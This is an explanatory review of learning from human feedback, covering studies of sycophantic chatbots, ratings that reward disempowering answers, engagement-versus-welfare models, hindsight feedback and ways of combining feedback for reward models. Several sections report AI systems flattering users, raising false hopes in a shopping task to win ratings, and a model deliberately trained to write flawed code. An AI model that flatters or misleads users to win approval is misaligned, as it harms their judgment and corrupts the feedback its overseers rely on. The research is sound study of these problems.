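People can also approve of an answer that harms them even when they can see everything relevant in it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in real use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used language models to flag conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over their moral judgments, or act against their own values. In one pattern, users asked Claude for complete romantic messages and advice on when to send them, then apparently sent the messages unchanged.

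A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common severe risk, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The ratings were different when there were signs that harm had actually occurred. The share of thumbs-up was well below average when users had acted on the model's words and come to see the action as out of character. Some wrote "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent. But the share was above average when users had adopted false beliefs. Users can therefore report a harm they recognize through their ratings, but someone who has been convinced of something false has no reason to complain, like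 the user who trusts the wrong figure.

These comparisons don't show that the risky behavior caused the high ratings. Users chose whether to rate, each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The low ratings for regretted actions also partly reflect how the researchers identified those cases, because expressions of regret were among the signs they used.

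Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model (another name for a reward model) would favor disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and had a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers choose among them. Its choices neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers by much, although users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest an increase.

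### Experiments with flattering answers

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of flattery from the traits of people who seek it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

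People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment.

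The comparison was with a chatbot that disapproved, so some of the difference could come from people disliking criticism, or from criticism making them more willing to apologize. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a separate test of single conversations about conflicts, the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more than the neutral one did. The two studies measured different things, but this result is a reason to doubt that flattery explains the whole effect on apologies.

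The main experiment lasted three weeks and assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal decisions of doubtful wisdom, such as neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than those with the neutral one. But they were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others, and their general emotional well-being didn't differ.

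This harm was small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory. The evidence that people prefer flattery is stronger. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

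### When usage rises and welfare falls

People may keep using a product without being satisfied with it, although developers sometimes treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how this assumption can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. It compares the company to a host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. A guest may have enjoyed the chips, or may have been unable to stop eating them and be hoping that the host puts the bowl away.

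Their model describes a person reading a feed of posts or videos. A forward-looking self has a real interest in the content, and after each item there is a probability q that this interest continues. An impulsive self responds to the item just seen and, with probability p, moves on to the next one automatically. Each item is worth v on average while the interest lasts and nothing afterward, and it always costs W, the value of doing something else. The average number of items per visit is

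1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

and the average benefit is

(v − W) / (1 − q) − p · W / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers those they consumed because they couldn't stop. If the benefit would be negative, the forward-looking self stays away altogether. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
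| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Hard to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Hardest to stop | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A 10-item visit can give a person a benefit of 10 or none, and the log looks the same in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can change only p, the setting that produces the longest visits gives users no benefit. If the company kept raising p, use would climb steadily until people suddenly quit.

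In the model, usage and benefit can rise together up to a point if items become more valuable as they become harder to resist, so engaging content isn't necessarily bad. The model also describes feeds, whereas a chatbot user usually arrives with a task. But a chatbot can have something like a high p if every answer ends by offering more. A user who needed only three sentences for the manager might accept offers of a table, a slide and a new title, and the log would record a long and apparently successful conversation.

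### Asking after the consequences

If early judgments are unreliable, a developer can ask for feedback later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with a shopping chatbot. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which products had it. Under ordinary training, a simulated customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. Under "hindsight simulation", the customer first decided what to buy, another language model simulated the outcome, and the customer then gave feedback. That outcome depended on whether the television had 8K resolution, which the chatbot couldn't change even if it had raised the customer's hopes.

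Two hundred people then used chatbots trained in these two ways. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The measure of true benefit is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on price.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
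| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings couldn't distinguish a chatbot that left most buyers with regrets from one that served them fairly well. This is strong evidence for showing people consequences when they are easy to establish. But this was an easy case, with small models, made-up purchases and a table of correct product features.

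In the summary example, a simulated manager would object to the wrong figure only if the simulator checked it against the report. Otherwise, the manager would be satisfied and the error would earn approval again. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to raise false hopes, because the answer doesn't influence the simulated outcome. Simulation therefore protects against exaggeration but doesn't supply missing facts. A real manager's complaint would supply them, but it might come weeks later or never reach the developer.

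Delay also helps little if nothing changes the person's mind in the meantime. Most of the Claude users who acted on false beliefs went on believing them. People in the three-week experiment kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful.

### Asking about regret

People who can't stop can often describe the problem themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they wanted to spend and comparing that with how much they spent. In the table, a person facing content that is hard to stop consuming wants 5 items and consumes 9. The difference of 4 equals p / (1 − p), so p is 0.8. The developer couldn't have learned this from the 9 alone.

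Reducing regret shouldn't become the goal, because people who never use a product have no regret to report. Surveys also yield far less data than usage logs. The paper therefore recommends using surveys to find out whether usage rises with benefit for a given kind of content, and relying on usage only where it does. Another check is whether visits get longer while fewer people visit, as would happen if content became harder to stop consuming. This check would not detect flattery, because people who received it were more willing to return.

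### Expert and assisted raters

Experts with enough time can find errors that users miss. In the question-answering experiment, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Checking every answer this way would be far too expensive, but a developer could afford to check a small sample.

A cheaper option is to show ordinary raters where to check. An assistant could display each figure in the summary beside the matching passage of the report, so that a rater could spot the error in seconds. *Label Over Logic?* found that people and language models made different mistakes in judging arguments, which suggests that they could catch some of each other's. But the language models were highly confident about fallacious arguments, so a rater who deferred to a confident assistant could judge less accurately than without help.

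There is little evidence yet on how well assistance helps raters catch errors that training has made persuasive. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of assisted raters had not included subtle, misleading errors. They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

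Assistance also can't make people dislike flattery, because the flattered person isn't missing a fact about the text. An outside rater with no stake in the conflict might judge the advice more soberly, but using that rater's judgment replaces the user's preference with someone else's.

### Who decides what serves the user

Overriding what people say they want needs its own justification. Correcting the figure is easy to justify because the developer is applying the user's own standard with better information. The user asked for a summary of the report and would object to the error if they saw it.

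The justification is weaker for flattery. Cheng and colleagues used a Reddit community's verdicts as their main evidence that people were in the wrong, and they acknowledge that these verdicts reflect a particular population's norms. Some users also want the support. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9% of the discussions it examined, but other users valued ChatGPT's validation and compared it to established principles of psychotherapy. Someone who knows the chatbot will take their side and wants comfort rather than advice isn't obviously making a mistake.

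Sharma and colleagues also caution that the high ratings might reflect a robust human desire to defer, and that deferring isn't harmful in itself. They warn that a model which substitutes its own values for the user's "however well-intentioned, risks disempowering them". A developer who trained the model to withhold every answer that might encourage dependence could do the same kind of harm that the study set out to measure.

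Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as two selves and assume that the forward-looking self has the person's actual preferences. This is plausible for someone who wishes they had stopped scrolling an hour ago, but plans can also be mistaken. A user might decide on Monday to read only thorough summaries and find by Thursday that three sentences are enough. The later choice could reflect impatience or what the user learned from three days of reading thorough summaries.

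Developers can avoid some of these judgments by letting users commit in advance to how the chatbot should treat them. A user could ask it to challenge their plans, to stop offering extras, or to suggest a break after half an hour. Such a setting follows a preference the user has stated. It also provides evidence about other users' interests. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if more people add breaks as the company increases engagement, the extra use probably makes them worse off. But settings won't help people who don't see a problem, and most of those who tried the sycophantic chatbot alongside the alternatives chose to keep it.

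## Combining several kinds of feedback

Developers often have several kinds of feedback on the same answer, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, users' edits, and a paid expert's critique. They can model all of them jointly in one probabilistic model, or train a separate reward model on each kind and combine the weighted scores. They can also use a small set of detailed judgments to interpret a large set of simple ones, or extract more than one signal from the same reaction.

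### One model for every signal

The choice formula gives the probability of any signal under a given hypothesis about what the person wants. Jeon and colleagues combine signals by multiplying these probabilities:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) · P(c₂ | r) · … · P(cₙ | r)

Here r is a hypothesis about the person's reward function, and c₁ to cₙ are the signals. Each signal has its own choice set and its own reliability, β. Multiplying their likelihoods is correct only if the signals are independent given r, which fails if, for example, one careless moment affects two of them.

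The values of β act as weights. Suppose the hypotheses are again "wants short" and "wants thorough", with the same rewards and equal starting probabilities. The user carefully cuts one summary to three sentences (β = 2) but clicks on the longer version in three hurried comparisons (β = 0.5). The edit multiplies the odds of "wants short" by exp(2), and each click divides them by exp(0.5). The final odds are exp(0.5), so the probability of "wants short" is 0.62. A developer who assumed that the clicks were as reliable as the edit would calculate a probability of 0.02.

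Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recommend estimating β separately for each kind of feedback, and guessing low if that isn't possible. In their simulations, overestimating β was much more harmful than underestimating it, because it made the learner too confident in people's mistakes. To estimate β, they gave people a goal and measured how reliably their choices matched it. In a test with seven people in a grid world, estimating β helped most when the system could also choose which kind of feedback to request.

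However, estimating β did not help when the simulated people were overoptimistic about outcomes. A low β describes random errors, but a user who overlooks wrong figures makes the same error every time.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) includes ratings in the same model by treating each one as a comparison with an imaginary item. It identifies a simple, realistic setting in which splitting a fixed budget between ratings and comparisons gives more accurate results than spending it all on either.

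### What the choice of feedback reveals

A user who edits a summary could have pressed a thumb or asked for a new version instead. Jeon and colleagues call this decision "meta-choice" and treat it as evidence about the user's preferences:

P(feedback type i) ∝ exp(β₀ · Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the average reward that the person would get by using type i, and β₀ measures how well they choose among types. In one simulation, a robot was heading for a goal near some lava, and a person could either correct its path or switch it off. If every possible correction led through the lava, switching off told the learner more about the danger than it would have if corrections hadn't been available. If the person corrected the robot when they could have switched it off, the learner inferred that reaching the goal was important.

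Suppose the summary user can either edit the text or ask for a new summary, and a new summary is worth 8 to them. An edited summary is worth 10 if length is the only problem, and 3 if the content is also bad. With β₀ at 0.5, the user edits 73% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second. After seeing an edit, a learner that started at 50–50 would therefore put the probability that the content is fine at 0.91. But the user edited the summary because they hadn't noticed the wrong figure, so here meta-choice makes the learner more confident in an error.

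The inference also fails if people don't choose between kinds of feedback deliberately. When Jeon and colleagues simulated people who picked a type at random, a learner that assumed the choice was deliberate did much worse. Someone may press thumbs-down instead of writing a critique because it's quicker. The researchers suggest the formula could include effort, but a developer would then have to estimate that too.

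### Asking for the most useful kind

A system that can request feedback can also choose which type to request. It can calculate how much the answer to each possible question would reduce its uncertainty on average, then ask the question with the largest expected reduction. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at first, while comparisons were best later for refining what the system had learned.

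That order doesn't always hold. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons taught the learner more than demonstrations when people made many errors, even with the same β for both. A demonstration is a choice among a huge number of options, many of which reveal little, while a system can pick two informative options for a comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people may become less reliable as they tire, so the best kind of question can change during a session.

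Some questions also take more effort to answer than others. *Beyond Labels* (2026) divides the expected information by the effort of answering, which it estimates for a word-classification task. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also considers how likely the person is to answer in the requested format. Suppose a thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides 0.19 bits and takes two seconds, while a typed comment provides 3 bits and takes 20. The comment provides more information per second of the user's time (0.15 bits against about 0.1). But if 40% of users give a thumb when asked and only 2% write a comment, a request for a thumb yields 0.076 bits on average and a request for a comment yields 0.06. Which request is better depends on whether the developer wants to save users' time or interrupt them less often.

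All these calculations use the developer's model of how people answer. If the model wrongly assumes that users check figures, the system might ask them to compare an accurate summary with an inaccurate one and then draw the wrong conclusion from their answers.

### Separate reward models and their weights

Developers can train a separate reward model for each signal and average the scores instead of building a joint model. They then have to choose how much weight each score gets, as Meta's researchers did when they added predicted heart reactions to their reward.

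Suppose 1,000 users have rated each of two summaries thumbs up or thumbs down. An expert has also checked both against the report and written in a single critique that the short summary is unusable because a figure is wrong, and that the long one is accurate but wordy. A model converts the critique into a score of 0.1 for the short summary and 0.7 for the long one. The last three columns show the combined score for different weights on the expert's score, with the remaining weight on the users' ratings.

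| Summary | Share of thumbs-up | Expert score | Expert weight 0.1 | Expert weight 0.25 | Expert weight 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three sentences, wrong figure | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.625 | 0.45 |
| Five sentences, correct figure | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.625 | 0.65 |

Training favors the accurate summary if the expert's critique has a weight above 0.25. Below that, it favors the short summary with the wrong figure. If the developer pools all the records and counts each one equally, the critique's weight is only about 0.001. It would have to count as much as 333 thumbs ratings to produce a tie.

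Weighting the signals by their statistical precision doesn't resolve the conflict between the users and the expert. The average of 1,000 thumbs has very little random error, so if the expert's scores typically vary by 0.2, this method gives the expert a weight of less than 1%. The thumbs precisely measure what users think of the summary, but users don't know it contains a factual error. It makes more sense to use each signal for what its source can judge, for example by rejecting any summary in which the expert finds a wrong figure and using the thumbs to choose among the rest. The conflict also disappears if the model can write a third summary that is both short and accurate, which should score well with any weights.

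Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained separate reward models on six kinds of feedback in ten environments. Six involved controlling simulated bodies, one was a robot-arm task and three were driving tasks. The feedback types were:

- ratings from 1 to 10;
- comparisons of two short stretches of behavior;
- demonstrations by an expert policy;
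- corrections, in which an expert policy improved on the learner's behavior;
- descriptions, which gave a score to a whole group of similar situations and actions;
- comparisons of two such descriptions.

Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally led to the best policies, though demonstrations worked best in Swimmer, one of the simulated bodies. Ordinary comparisons were never clearly the best, since other types of feedback matched or beat them. Descriptions were also more robust to added noise.

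The researchers then averaged all six reward models, either equally or with more weight on the less uncertain ones. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the combination matched the best single type of feedback. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes did worse. Preliminary tests suggested that combining only some of the types works better than combining all six.

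The experiments had no human participants; software generated the ratings, comparisons and descriptions from the true reward. The descriptions used the average true reward of each group of situations, which people would find hard to provide. The experiments show that the reward models can learn from all six types of feedback, but they don't show which type people are good at giving. The researchers left language models to future work.

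In the HelpSteer2-Preference study, training a reward model on ratings and then on comparisons worked slightly better than using either alone. Wang and colleagues also collected the human annotators' written reasons for their preferences, but these didn't help. A model trained to write such reasons before choosing an answer reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for one trained to state only the choice. The researchers caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks and let annotators explain their preferences in any form.

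### A few critiques and many labels

Newer studies check a reward model's reasoning against the reasons people give, instead of having the model imitate those reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models that write a critique before choosing between two answers. When these models chose the answer people preferred, their critiques were still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only two possible answers, a model can easily be right for the wrong reason, and training on the choice alone rewards it anyway.

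One method gives a reward of 1 for the right choice, plus a bonus if the critique makes the same main points as a human critique. Most datasets contain no human critiques, so its developers trained another model to predict this reward and used it on pairs with only a preference label. The results were comparable to those obtained with human critiques for all the data.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, make the bonus more detailed. They had 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only. One model learns from the human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. The bonus is proportional to

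2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. Suppose the list for the user's summary contains the excess length and the wrong figure. A critique that mentions only the length scores 0.67. If it also wrongly says that the figure matches the report, it scores 0.5.

With Qwen3-4B, this method averaged 69.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9 for the same reinforcement learning algorithm using labels alone. Training the model to imitate the human critiques gave 61.4, below the untrained model's 62.9. The benefit grew with the number of human critiques but was already visible with a small number. A policy trained with the resulting reward model also improved, scoring 87.1 on an instruction-following test, compared with 84.8 before training and 83.7 with a reward model trained on labels alone. Some of the improvement may come from Qwen3.7-Max,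 a stronger model that turned the human critiques into lists of points.

In both methods, the bonus applies only when the reward model's choice agrees with the label. If users preferred the short summary but the reward model chooses the long one because it detected the wrong figure in the short one, its reward is zero. The critiques can therefore improve how the model explains a label, but they can't correct a mistaken label.

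The labels in these studies were explicit, but the same approach can help interpret behavior. For example, the mouse-movement study used people's stated preferences to learn what their movements meant. A developer could also have experts check a few hundred copied summaries to find out how often users copy ones with wrong figures.

### Two signals from one reply

OpenClaw-RL turns each user reply into a vote of +1, −1 or 0, plus a written hint if the reply contains a correction. Wang and colleagues use the vote as the reward in a GRPO-style loss and put the hint into the prompt for self-distillation.

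The system adds the two losses:

loss = w₁ · (loss from the vote) + w₂ · (loss from the hint)

Both weights are 1 by default, though this doesn't mean that the signals have equal influence, because the losses can differ in size.

The researchers tested the system on three users simulated by Qwen3-32B: a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The table shows the average number of sessions before the model's first answer satisfied the user three times in a row.

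| Training signal | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |

Hints contain more information than votes, but training on hints alone was much slower, probably because many replies contain no correction. Combining the signals worked best. With separate models, however, the combined training was no faster than two systems that stored information about users' preferences without changing the model's weights, which needed about 15 sessions in both arrangements.

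The benefit also depended on choosing good hints. The system generates several and picks the one that least changes the model's most likely next words. In a test with a larger model, votes plus selected hints took about 12.5 sessions, while votes plus randomly chosen hints took 16.1, slightly more than votes alone (15.8).

These preferences were unusually easy to detect. For example, the simulated teaching assistant rejected any grading shorter than 100 tokens, and the student objected to features such as bold text. Real users might be less consistent and might not say what bothered them. If the summary user complains about the length, the −1 lowers the probability of the whole summary, including the wrong figure. But if they then thank the model for a shorter version with the same figure, the +1 raises that figure's probability again.

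### Errors that every signal shares

Combining feedback signals reduces error when some are too high and others too low. If one rater is too strict and another too lenient, their average may be about right. But if every score for a summary is 2 points too high because nobody noticed a wrong figure in it, any weighted average of those scores is also 2 points too high.

Treating related signals as independent makes the learner overconfident. Suppose half of all summaries have correct figures, and users approve 90% of those and 60% of the rest. A user presses thumbs-up, copies the summary, thanks the model and picks the summary in a comparison. If each signal had these rates and all four were independent, they would raise the probability that the figures are correct from 0.5 to 0.84. If all four come from a single quick reading, they provide no more evidence than one signal, and the probability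 should be 0.60. If users never checked figures, and so approved both kinds of summary at the same rate, it would stay at 0.5.

In OpenClaw-RL, the same model derives both signals, the vote and the hint, from one reply, so a misinterpretation of that reply can make both wrong.

Only a source with different information, such as the expert, can correct a shared error. If a developer saved money by sending experts only the summaries on which the other signals disagree, the experts would never see the summary with the wrong figure, because the thumbs, the copying and the thanks are all positive for it. To catch such errors, the developer would also have to send experts some summaries chosen at random.
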